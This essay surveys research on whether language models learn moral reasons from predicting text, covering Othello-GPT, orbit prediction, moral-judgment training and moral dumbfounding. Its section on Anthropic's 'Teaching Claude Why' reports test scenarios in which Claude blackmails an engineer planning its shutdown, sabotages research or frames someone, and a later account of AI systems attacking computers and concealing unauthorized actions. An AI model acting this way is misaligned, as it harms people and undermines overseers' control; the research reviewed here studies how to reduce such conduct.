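The sceptic's suspicion was correct in at least one case. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied BERT, a 2018 Google language model far weaker than current ones. Each test item gives a claim, a reason and two candidate warrants, which are statements that might connect the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The model has to choose between a warrant that other search engines don't redirect to Google and one that they all do.

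After training on 1,210 such items, BERT scored 77% in its best run, only three points below people with no training in the task. But the word "not" could help identify the correct warrant. In 64% of items, only one warrant contained it, and that warrant was correct 61% of the time. When Niven and Kao removed the claim and the reason, leaving no argument to follow, BERT still scored 71%. Restoring the reason added four points and restoring the claim added two, which together account for the rest of the 77%.

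They then balanced the cues by adding a copy of each item with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. BERT's best score fell to 53%, and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

The experiment shows that a model can nearly match people on a test of argument without following any arguments. It is weaker evidence about what models learn from predicting text, because the test had only two options per item, its wording happened to give away many of the answers, and with only 1,210 examples, learning a general rule would have helped little. But BERT relied on the word "not" less than simpler models did, because it had found subtler combinations of words. A better model might therefore find better cues rather than stop relying on cues.

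Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, found the same weakness on a larger scale. They tested how well BERT and three related models could tell sentences that contain an argument from sentences that don't, using 17 datasets with about 345,000 sentences. Each model did well on the kind of data it had trained on but markedly worse on other datasets, because it relied to varying degrees on words about the topic. A model might learn, for example, that sentences mentioning nuclear energy usually contain arguments. Training on several datasets together made the models more robust, as one would expect if variety makes topic words less useful for prediction.

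### A board that the model never saw

The best-known evidence that prediction can teach a model more than surface patterns comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Every move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, which flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of the discs already on the board, which a list of moves doesn't include.

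Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. Each game was just a list of squares, with no rules or description of the board. In new games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To check that it hadn't memorised the games, the researchers trained another copy without the quarter of all possible games that start with a particular one of the four opening moves. That copy's error rate was still 0.02%.

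They then trained a second network, called a probe, to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. At best, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 25% when it read an untrained model. A probe can find information that the model never uses, so they also edited the activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. Othello-GPT's predicted moves changed to fit the edited board, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the edit had done nothing. The edits worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, which couldn't have appeared in the training data.

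This is strong evidence that predicting a sequence can lead a model to represent a hidden state and use it, and later work supports that conclusion. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports a simpler, linear form of the board in the same model. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models on the game and found the board layout in all of them, with up to 99% accuracy.

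Othello-GPT's training conditions favoured learning the rules of the game. There are far too many possible games to memorise, the rules have no exceptions, and the players moved at random, so they had no habits to exploit. A version trained on only about 140,000 championship games predicted illegal moves 5.17% of the time.

The learned board may also be incomplete. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The models often got squares wrong, but the board they produced frequently allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. They had recovered enough of the board to list the legal moves.

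Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, help explain this. They found that a model represents the board squares that affect the next move better than the other squares, but represents the other squares better than chance too. A model can use what it works out at one point in a text to predict later tokens, so training also rewards information that only becomes useful later. The model also runs the same calculations at every position, so something it learned for one position appears at others.

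This matters for moral argument, where a fact may become relevant only several posts later. Pete's having turned down other help may not help predict the next word, but it helps predict Gwen's reply to Colin. When Rofin and colleagues trained small models on children's stories without rewarding them for computing information useful only for later words, the loss rose by about 30%, although the models still learned simple grammar. But the Othello results suggest that a model would more reliably represent the considerations that change the next few replies than the full set.

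### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

Vafa and colleagues also ran an experiment that favours the sceptic. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws, wrote the positions as tokens, and trained a model on 10 million sequences. The model's predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

To find out whether the model had learned the law of gravity, the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet. A model that already used Newton's law should learn this from a small number of true forces, but this model's predictions were poor. The researchers then searched for the formula that best fitted its predicted forces in each of five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass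 and didn't depend on distance. When they used the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they found the correct law every time.

Part of the problem was the way the positions were written. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that dividing each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens did not show the model which positions were close together, and it could hardly work out gravity without distances. They gave new models the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training to stop errors building up. Models that could use the last 100 positions learned the ellipse each planet follows, the pattern Johannes Kepler discovered before Newton explained it. Models that could use only the last two positions represented Newton's forces almost exactly.

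The ellipse-fitting models predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. This is a problem for the argument that lower loss leads towards the process behind the text. Newton's law produced every orbit in the data, yet the models with lower loss represented that law less well. An ellipse is a true and compact description of the whole path, so it is more than a surface pattern, but it doesn't explain why the planet moves that way. The moral equivalent might be a model that predicts Gwen's posts from the overall pattern of everything she has written, without representing what she is objecting to now.

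### Training text that favours rules

Variety is the condition with the clearest experimental support. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained models on several kinds of task, including predicting balls drawn from urns with different mixtures. With few urns, the models memorised the mixtures and identified which urn the balls came from. With many, they estimated the mixture from the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The loss on new tasks rose during training when there were 10 training tasks and fell when there were 100.

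In between, Wurgaft and colleagues found that a model could learn the general method and then lose it. Memorising gives a lower loss on urns that recur, so longer training moved these models back to memorising. More training on the same moral arguments might likewise improve a model's predictions about familiar disputes but worsen its predictions about unfamiliar ones.

How the text presents its steps also matters. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds of 1,024 states, in which actions obeyed rules such as "right undoes left". They withheld 5% of the moves from training, each of which followed from the rule and the moves the model had seen. When the training text showed every intermediate state, models fitted the moves they had seen but stayed at chance on the withheld ones. When the intermediate states were hidden, so that models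 had to combine actions internally, they averaged 96% on the withheld moves for three kinds of rule but still failed on a fourth.

The pattern partly held when Detkov and Thomson took language models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further on invented family facts. The models scored about 1% on withheld facts about grandparents after training on sentences like "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera", but 73% after training on sentences like "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Neither wording taught them to infer "Ines's child is Dana" from "Dana's parent is Ines", perhaps because a parent can have several children.

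This may support the argument from prediction, since people who argue about right and wrong rarely state every step. Gwen doesn't say that it's wrong to let down someone who is counting on you, so a model has to supply that connection itself. But family relations are much tidier than moral ones. Accuracy in the artificial worlds also dropped from 95% to 49% when a withheld move took two rounds of inference instead of one, although training on longer sequences of hidden steps restored it to 95%.

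Another helpful kind of text describes what would have happened if one thing had been different. *CausalNTP* (2026) concludes from theory and artificial data that including such counterfactual cases matters most for learning what causes what. Moral arguments contain many such cases. When Colin says that nobody would blame Ruth if she had spent the morning in hospital with her mother, he changes her reason for breaking the promise but not the promise itself.

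### How far moral argument meets these conditions

Together, the experiments suggest that a model is more likely to learn rules when the text combines parts in many ways, there is enough text to show how the parts combine, the model has enough capacity to represent the rules, and few shortcuts predict the text equally well.

Moral argument easily meets the condition about combinations. People argue about promises, wills, wars and unpaid babysitters, and they can raise almost any objection to almost any complaint. Current models probably have enough capacity too, since they are vastly larger than Othello-GPT, though a larger model can also store more surface cues.

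It is harder to judge whether there is enough data. A large model's training text contains a lot of moral argument, but much of it repeats a few disputes, and rare pairings can contribute very little to the average loss, as in the invented forum. The text should include enough examples of common considerations, such as consent, ignorance or coercion, for a model to learn how they affect verdicts across many kinds of case, but it may not include enough examples of considerations that matter in only a few unusual situations.

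Shortcuts are a bigger problem for moral argument than for the other cases. In a thread, the tone of the first post, the habits of each writer, the politics of the forum and the verdicts already given all help predict the next reply. Better data wouldn't remove these shortcuts, because they are part of what produces the text. Gwen's grudge explains her verdict, so even a perfect predictor would use it. Moral reasons also constrain replies less than Othello's rules constrain moves. The rules determine exactly which moves are legal, but a good objection only makes it more likely that someone will change their mind.

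So prediction probably rewards learning both general rules for the common considerations and cues for much of the rest. A model can save bits by tracking Gwen's grudge and save more by also tracking what she says about Pete. But this is an inference from games, orbits and artificial symbols. Testing it on ethics requires cases where the cues and the considerations support different verdicts, which could be made by rewording a familiar dilemma or adding a distracting detail. In the airport threads, such a case would be a complaint in which she had asked him to destroy her diary, he read it instead, and someone objects that she had released him from that promise too.

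## Does training on reasons teach more than training on verdicts?

A corpus might contain thousands of lines about promises. In every line that ends with "wrong", someone broke a promise and the person they let down lost money. In every line that ends with "not wrong", someone kept a promise and nobody lost anything. A model trained on this corpus could learn that breaking promises is wrong, that costing people money is wrong, or that only doing both is wrong. All three rules fit every line, so they give the same prediction loss, and a million more lines of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. A few lines ending "wrong, because he had promised" would favour the first rule.

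So reasons can teach a model something that verdicts leave open. But the extra words might help only by pointing the model to the right part of the story, as "look at the promise" would, without teaching it how a promise makes the act wrong. Most experiments that compare the two kinds of training can't easily rule this out.

### What models pick up from judgments

The best-known attempt to teach a model morality from judgments is Delphi, which Liwei Jiang and colleagues described in 2021 and again in a 2025 journal paper. They trained a language model further on descriptions of situations paired with people's judgments of them. *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) relays a criticism that Delphi's developers wanted a model of how people should behave but used a method that teaches what people happen to approve of.

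Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models* that models also generalise poorly when they learn to go straight from a situation to a judgment, and they cite the later Delphi paper as part of their evidence. They attribute the poor generalisation to the enormous number of ways people can describe situations that call for the same judgment.

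Two examples from the earlier of these papers show the difficulty. In one, someone kicks a child out of his own birthday party. In the other, someone doesn't tell their mother that they smoke weed. Annotators labeled both as undermining authority, which is one of the moral foundations, broad categories of moral concern that also include care, fairness and loyalty. The descriptions share almost no words, so a model that judges new cases by their resemblance to old ones has little to connect them. Liu and colleagues call this the pragmatic dilemma, after pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words.

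They first trained BERT, the Google model that had relied on the word "not" in the argument test, to sort 7,500 cases by moral foundation. It did far better on the cases it had trained on than on new ones. More training examples didn't improve its accuracy on new cases in one dataset and barely improved it in another. By comparison, more examples kept helping when the task was to tell positive sentences from negative ones.

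They then trained two larger models on 10,000 cases in several ways. Some versions gave a judgment immediately. Others first named the moral foundation, or wrote a rule of thumb such as "If you crash into someone's car, you should pay for their repairs." For one of the models, Mistral-7B, the words of its judgments overlapped with those of the human judgments as follows, where 1 is a perfect match:

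| What the model wrote before its judgment | Everyday situations | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Moral foundation | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Rule of thumb | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.31 |

On the chatbot replies, naming the moral foundation more than quadrupled the overlap, while writing out a rule of thumb about what is right or wrong didn't help at all. Liu and colleagues suspect that the rules of thumb made the task harder to learn because they are much longer than the judgments. Whatever the cause, it is hard to credit the improvement to reasons, because "Authority" helps predict what people will say about the birthday party but hardly explains what was wrong with throwing the child out.

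Liu and colleagues compared each test case with a random sample of training cases to see how the models handled new cases. For at least 97% of test cases, a model trained only on judgments was more likely to repeat a training case's judgment if its internal activity was similar for the two cases. Models that also learned the foundations depended less on near copies. But the training cases that helped them most were generally no more likely to share the test case's foundation, so Liu and colleagues conclude that the models were still generalising by similarity of meaning.

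This is weaker evidence against moral reasoning than it may seem. A model that judged cases by the reasons in them would represent cases that share a reason as similar, so it would also treat similar cases alike. In the comparison task, BERT generalised well even though only about half of the most helpful training cases had the same label as the test case, which is roughly what chance would produce with two labels. A low share of matching labels therefore can't be a reliable sign of poor generalisation. The failure to improve with more examples is better evidence, though it comes from a 2018 model.

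### The same rewards with different explanations

*Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that is a close counterpart to the invented corpus about promises, though it has nothing to do with morality. The researchers trained agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards, to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. In one version, the right object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could earn every reward by attending to any one of the three. The researchers then tested the agents in rooms where one object was unique in colour, another in shape and another in texture.

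Agents trained on rewards alone tended to choose by colour, the simplest feature. Other groups of agents also had to predict short explanations during training, and each group's explanations always mentioned one particular feature. In the test, these agents chose the object that was unique in that feature more than 85% of the time. All the groups had received the same rewards, and none received explanations during the test.

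If we treat a reward as a verdict, these agents had identical verdicts but different stated reasons, and they behaved differently once those reasons supported different choices. This comparison is much cleaner than any in the moral experiments.

Explanations also helped on a harder task, in which the right object was unique in only one feature. The other features came in pairs, so the agent had to compare all four objects. Agents that predicted explanations succeeded over 90% of the time. In a two-dimensional room, agents without explanations relied on position and colour and solved the task only when the unique feature was one of those two. In a three-dimensional room, they did little better than chance.

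In a third task, the agent could use a magic wand to change one object's colour, shape or texture in each of three practice rounds. It had to find out by experimenting which of these features determined the reward, then use that feature to choose correctly in a fourth round worth ten times as much. Only agents that predicted explanations learned to do this. In this task, though, the explanations during training named the feature that mattered, which the agent could otherwise only infer from the rewards.

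Lampinen and colleagues ran controls to test whether any extra information would have helped as much. Some agents had to reconstruct the images they saw, which supplies far more information than a sentence does, and still failed without explanations. Explanations taken at random from other rooms did not help. Explanations that fitted the room but did not depend on what the agent had just done helped less than ones that did. Showing the agent the explanations without making it predict them did not help. This last result gives some support to the argument from prediction, because a language model also has to predict the reasons in its training text.

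The controls show that the extra information has to be relevant, but not that it has to be a reason. Lampinen and colleagues expect that predictions without language would probably work too, if they drew attention to the same features of the task. They also mention less successful attempts, including a 2021 study in which Hase and Bansal found no improvement from having models predict explanations in language tasks.

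Real moral discourse is also much worse training data. The explanations came from a computer program that had access to the true rule, so they were always correct and consistent with one another. The reasons Gwen and Colin give may be wrong or contradict each other.

### Spelling out the steps to a judgment

Liu and several co-authors then tried to teach models the steps that people usually leave unsaid. Their cases were a chatbot's replies to users, such as advice to brush your teeth with laundry detergent. Annotators had marked whether they agreed with each reply, disagreed or were neutral, and the researchers kept only the 26% of cases on which all the annotators gave the same answer.

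They then put a series of questions about each reply to a larger model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It had to list the actions that the reply mentions and their likely consequences, say which moral foundations those consequences uphold or violate, and say whether the reply favours them. Finally, it had to explain the human judgment, which the researchers supplied. They trained three small models, with between 1 and 7 billion connection strengths, to write out steps like these and then a judgment. They tested the models on held-out cases from the same dataset, using three sizes of training set, which made nine combinations:

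| What the small models learned to produce | Accuracy across the nine combinations |
|---|---|
| Judgment only | 15–50% |
| Judgment only, given the correct moral foundations | 8–43% |
| An ordinary step-by-step explanation, then the judgment | 63–67% |
| The specified steps, then the judgment | 69–77% |

Part of the large gap between training on judgments alone and training on judgments with steps probably reflects a failure of the judgment-only training. With three possible answers, always giving the most common one would be right at least a third of the time, and several of the models trained on judgments alone did worse. The last two rows make a fairer comparison because both kinds of model wrote something before answering and both learned from text written by the same DeepSeek model. The remaining gap suggests that the content of the steps mattered.

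In another test, Liu and colleagues paused a model just before its judgment and replaced the moral foundations it had written with the correct ones. Its accuracy improved, so its judgments depended partly on the foundations in its explanation.

The results are weak evidence about unfamiliar cases. The test cases came from the same dataset as the training cases, and accuracy was much lower for sanctity than for care, which made up about 40% of the training data. The researchers didn't measure how much each step contributed.

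When the researchers asked the DeepSeek model for its judgments directly, it got 47% right, well below the small models that later learned from its explanations. It could write useful explanations because the researchers had told it the answers. The explanations were therefore rationalisations, but they still helped in training, perhaps because the steps came before the judgment.

### Refusing with more or less ethical reasoning

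Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) compared these kinds of training on a much more capable model in *Teaching Claude Why*. They were trying to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented scenarios that offered it an unethical way to reach a goal. In one, the model learned that an engineer planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, which gave it material for blackmail. In two others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over these three scenarios.

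The researchers first trained Claude on about 10,000 transcripts in which it refused to misbehave in very similar scenarios. For a second set, they generated new refusals after instructing Claude to, for example, think carefully about its role and oppose deception, then removed these instructions before training. Claude made the right choice every time in both sets, but it reasoned more about ethics in the second.

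| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals with little ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals of the second kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The drop from 15% to 3% is strong evidence that something besides the decision to refuse matters. The pattern held when the researchers repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set. But the first set also contained some reasons, so the comparison doesn't fully separate verdicts from reasons. In one of that set's transcripts, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity.

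The instructions may also have affected more than the reasoning. They told the model to be open about its uncertainty, respect established rules and leave final decisions to humans. In a sample transcript from the second set, the AI plans to document an unfair situation and raise it through the proper channels. So the better results might come partly from learning what to do instead of sabotage, not only from learning why sabotage is wrong.

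### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table is more surprising, because in those transcripts a person had the dilemma and Claude only gave advice, whereas in the tests Claude had to act for itself. Training on this advice still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about refusing. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks how much of the network an automated defence should be able to affect without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number and instead explains why an earlier automated response that cut off 47,000 customers is relevant, why a heat wave changes the risks, and who should take part in the decision.

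Training on the advice also did better on tests less like the training data. The model trained on it had the best overall score on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for a broad range of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests reduced misbehaviour on those tests but not on the held-out measures. Anthropic had seen something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

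Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the advice works because it teaches ethical reasoning as well as correct answers, but one of their own checks complicates this explanation. Claude drafted each piece of advice in the dataset, then rewrote it using the relevant part of its constitution. Training on the first drafts left misbehaviour at 19%, hardly better than with no further training, so advice about ethics was not enough by itself. The rewriting may have improved the reasons, but it may also have improved the recommendations or added more of the constitution's content. Training on the rewritten recommendations without the reasons would help separate these possibilities.

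### Documents and stories that explain

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about the constitution, written to resemble blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. A model trained on a large, well-made set of both, then given some ordinary training as an assistant, blackmailed the engineer in 19% of runs, compared with 65% without the stories and documents. The stories weren't about blackmail, but many narrated the AI character's thoughts, including the reasons for its actions.

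A model might only memorise such documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open questions about values and blackmailed less, and the researchers take this as a sign that the models had absorbed some of the content. But these models had trained on different amounts of text, and more text could improve memory and behaviour separately. The models also gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can evidently learn the reasons in a document without fully adopting them.

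Stories about decent AIs could also help without teaching reasons, by changing what the model predicts an AI character will do. Kutasov and colleagues think that a base model treats the blackmail test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it as science fiction would. This fits their finding that, in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a different name. They say that any collection of stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

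Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), another Anthropic researcher, gave a less hopeful account of such training in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorized actions. By then, Anthropic had been using the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* in its released models since Claude Opus 4.5.

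The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that explanations carry over better than bare examples of good behaviour, but a better method can still fall well short of what its developers want. They also warn that a perfect score on their tests doesn't rule out misbehaviour in scenarios the tests don't cover. Lindsey's assessment is a reason to doubt that a few million tokens of good advice give a model a general grasp of why certain acts are wrong, because a model with that grasp should be less sensitive to the setting.

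### Reasons or just more information?

These experiments suggest that training on suitable explanations usually teaches a model more than training on the same decisions with little or no explanation, and that the benefit sometimes extends to quite different cases. It is less clear how much this reveals about ordinary text prediction, because the language models had all read vast amounts of text before they were trained on a small, carefully made set of reasons. The 3 million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas probably brought out something Claude already had, rather than teaching it what is wrong with blackmail. That might be knowledge of moral reasons, as the argument from prediction would suggest, or a familiar type of character who gives thoughtful advice and doesn't blackmail people.

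A more direct test would be to train small models from scratch on the same verdicts and the same amount of text, but with different explanations. In the corpus about promises, one model could be trained on "wrong, because he had promised" and another on "wrong, because she lost money". A third could get a true but irrelevant remark, and a fourth only a hint, such as "the promise is what counts". Researchers could then test the models on broken promises where nobody lost anything. If the results matched the work on odd objects, the first model would judge these wrong and the second wouldn't. But the model given the hint might do as well as the first. If so, the explanation would have helped only by identifying the relevant feature.

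Distinguishing those two models would require text that includes more of the argument. Suppose some lines about borrowed tools explain that the lender was counting on getting them back, and that the borrower did no wrong once the lender had said to keep them. Lines about promises explain only that the other person was counting on them. The researchers then describe a man who promised to drive a woman to the airport but doesn't after she tells him not to bother. A model that has learned only to look for broken promises would classify his action as wrong, while one that has learned why the promise mattered could infer that it wasn't, because she was no longer counting on the lift.

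## Do the reasons people write down produce their verdicts?

Gwen made up her mind about Ruth before she thought of Pete, and found her reason afterwards. If most people argue this way, a model trained on their arguments learns mainly how people defend verdicts, and much less about how they reach them. The argument from prediction could still hold, since it requires only that people respond to each other's points. But what a model can learn from moral discourse depends on how often the reasons people state are the ones that led to their verdicts, and on whether arguments change anyone's mind.

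### Judging first and arguing afterwards

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), the psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued that moral reasoning rarely causes moral verdicts. In his social intuitionist model, verdicts usually come from intuitions, which appear suddenly, bring a feeling of approval or disapproval, and involve no conscious weighing of evidence. Reasoning is slower, takes effort, and mostly starts when someone asks for a justification. Haidt compares people giving these justifications to lawyers building a case.

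The model has four main links. Gwen reads about the concert and immediately feels that Ruth behaved badly. She then looks for arguments to support that verdict. Her arguments may persuade Colin, though Haidt thinks they would work by triggering a new intuition in him rather than by their logic. Colin may also move towards her verdict simply because he likes her. Haidt adds two links that he considers rarer. People sometimes reason their way to a verdict that goes against a weak intuition, and sometimes their feelings change when they imagine themselves in another person's place.

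Much of Haidt's evidence came from studies of things other than moral judgment. For example, students with strong opinions about the death penalty accepted research that supported their view and criticised research that didn't. He therefore offered his model as a plausible alternative to theories centred on reasoning, not as an established fact.

### Verdicts without reasons

The model's best-known support comes from a story about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once while on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Haidt reports that most people immediately call this wrong, suggest harms the story rules out, and eventually say they can't explain their verdict but still hold it. Psychologists call this moral dumbfounding.

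Björklund, Haidt and Murphy (2000) reported the original experiment, which involved about 30 students at the University of Virginia, in *Moral dumbfounding*. According to *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, the students judged three stories and were asked to do two odd things, one of which was to drink juice that had touched a sterilised cockroach. The researchers expected calm reasoning about one story, in which a man steals a drug to save his wife, and dumbfounding about the rest. An experimenter challenged whatever reasons the students gave. The share who accepted what Julie and Mark did rose from 20% at first to 32% by the end, so about two thirds still condemned it.

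Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, objected that the students may have had good reasons that the experimenter had ruled out. They asked 24 other students to rate how believable parts of the story were, from 0 to 100. The claim that the siblings would keep their secret averaged 83, the claim that sex wouldn't damage their relationship averaged 25, and the claim that it would have no bad consequences averaged 20.

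They then interviewed 28 students, of whom 21 condemned the siblings. The interviewer insisted that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody who heard this changed their verdict, but most dropped some of their reasons, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. By the usual signs, these students were dumbfounded. Yet none of the 21 believed that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the inconsistency to 17 of them, all 17 agreed that they shouldn't have dropped their reasons. Most said that they had felt pressured, or had thought they were supposed to assume that no harm was possible.

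In a third study, just 14 of 53 students both believed the story was harmless and thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it harms someone. Four of the 14 condemned the siblings. After interviews, only one both still condemned them and admitted that this conflicted with his other answers.

These results show that the original procedure greatly exaggerated how many people lack reasons, but not that the reasons produced the verdicts. If Colin mentioned Pete's bad back, Gwen would agree that it made things worse, but the bad back couldn't have led her to a verdict she had already reached. McHugh, McGann and colleagues make this objection in *Reasons or rationalizations*. In their largest study, 125 of the 502 online participants saw nothing wrong with what the siblings did, yet more than half of those 125 endorsed a principle that Royzman and colleagues had counted as a reason to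 condemn it. Endorsing a principle is therefore poor evidence that someone's verdict is based on it.

McHugh and colleagues applied a stricter test, attributing a verdict to a principle only if the participant had also mentioned the principle unprompted. To attribute it to a principle about harm, they also required the participant to disapprove of other risky activities, such as boxing. After these exclusions, 69 participants, or 14% of the full sample, had chosen the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". The boxing test seems too strict, since people can object to endangering a family relationship without objecting to a sport. Some participants may also have chosen that answer to avoid the effort of thinking.

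Even so, later studies have found dumbfounding repeatedly, at lower rates than the original study. *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017) reports rates of 20% and 16% in two computer-based studies. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested people in China and India, and a third group mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. Depending on the story and the group, between 9% and 38% said an act was wrong but that they couldn't think of a reason. In one story, a man breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week. Most people saw nothing wrong with this, but 22 of the 66 who called it wrong couldn't give a reason.

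Some people may struggle to justify a verdict because they are asked about the act when their objection is to the person. Uhlmann and Zhu found that people were dumbfounded less often when they had to justify a judgment of the person rather than of the harmless but offensive act. Gwen might find it easier to explain why she thinks Ruth is selfish than why going to the concert was wrong.

Dumbfounding affects a minority of people and probably matters little for training text, because people who can't think of a reason seldom write arguments. People who do give reasons may be wrong about what led them to their verdicts, which would be a more serious problem. To test this, researchers have to find out what changes people's verdicts and compare it with the reasons they give.

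### Principles that people follow but can't state

In *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) gave 332 online volunteers pairs of stories that differed in one respect. In several of them, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge so that the man's body will slow the boxcar. Jeff sees the man about to fall and doesn't pull a lever that would prevent it. Frank pushes the man off by hand. Dennis saves the five by pulling a lever that sends the boxcar down a side track, but the lever also happens to drop the man onto that track.

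Comparing Evan with each of the other three tests a different principle. Harm by action may be worse than harm by omission, harm through physical contact may be worse than harm without it, and harm intended as a means may be worse than harm foreseen as a side effect. The volunteers' ratings followed these principles in all 18 pairs, though in one pair the difference could easily have been chance. The researchers then showed volunteers some of the pairs in which their own ratings had followed a principle and asked them to explain the difference. They classified 526 explanations:

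| Principle behind the pair | Explanation could account for the ratings | Unsure how to explain them | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is worse than omission | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Contact is worse than no contact | 60% | 4% | 13% |
| Intended harm is worse than a side effect | 32% | 22% | 17% |

People usually knew that they had treated actions and omissions differently. They could often identify physical contact too, though they were less willing to defend it as morally important. But most couldn't explain why they had judged Evan more harshly than Dennis. In 29% of explanations for such pairs, they said they had made a mistake, such as clicking the wrong button, or assumed things that weren't in the story, compared with 10% for the pairs about actions and omissions. Because the researchers had written all the stories in the same way, the researchers concluded that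 people had made up some of these accounts on the spot.

The high figure for actions and omissions is weaker evidence that people reasoned from that principle, because they may have noticed the difference only when they saw the two stories side by side. Whether people apply the principle also depends on context. Bartels (2008) found that when people evaluated both choices together, the total harm affected their approval but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it didn't.

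The finding about intended harm has more support. In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues analysed answers from about 5,000 online volunteers. The act was judged permissible by 56% when a man's death was the means of saving five people, and by 72% when it was a side effect. Most people again failed to give a justification that fitted their answers, and the pattern varied little with age, sex, education or religion. Most of the volunteers came from English-speaking countries, though, so this doesn't show that the pattern is universal.

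A model could learn such a principle from verdicts even if nobody ever stated it. If the two kinds of case were equally common, a model that predicted from only the overall approval rate, 64%, would have an average loss of 0.943 bits per answer. A model that distinguished means from side effects would have an average loss of 0.923 bits, about 0.02 bits lower.

Hauser and colleagues also used a less carefully matched pair. In one story, Denise turns a train onto a side track where it will kill one person instead of five, and 89% approved. In the other, Frank shoves a heavy man in front of the train, and only 11% approved. Telling these stories apart saves a model about 0.5 bits, 25 times as much as in the closely matched pair, where the saving depends on the principle itself. But these stories differ in several ways at once, so a model could get the whole saving from the word "shove" without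 learning the principle.

Cushman and Young (2011) found evidence that the distinctions between actions and omissions and between means and side effects affect moral verdicts through the way people represent events in general, even when they make no moral judgment. A model might therefore learn much of what it needs to predict these verdicts from ordinary stories about plans and accidents, as well as from moral text.

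### Defending answers they never gave

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) gives more direct evidence that people can invent reasons after the fact. In this Swedish experiment, 160 people rated their agreement with moral statements on a paper survey, such as that governments should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale to fight crime. When participants turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came away and changed two of the statements to their opposites. Someone who had agreed with a ban now appeared to have agreed that governments should be permitted to monitor email. The researchers then asked participants to explain their answers.

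Participants missed most of the changes, and 69% missed at least one of the two. Many then argued clearly for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those arguments can't have produced their original answers, because they support the opposite view. Hall and several co-authors found the same effect in a 2013 study of political views before a Swedish election, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*.

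Some participants may have had mixed feelings. Someone who sees a case for and against monitoring email can sincerely argue either way, and people are probably harder to fool about a friend who let them down. But the arguments sounded ordinary, so a predictor that read only the arguments would have little to distinguish them from arguments for views people actually held.

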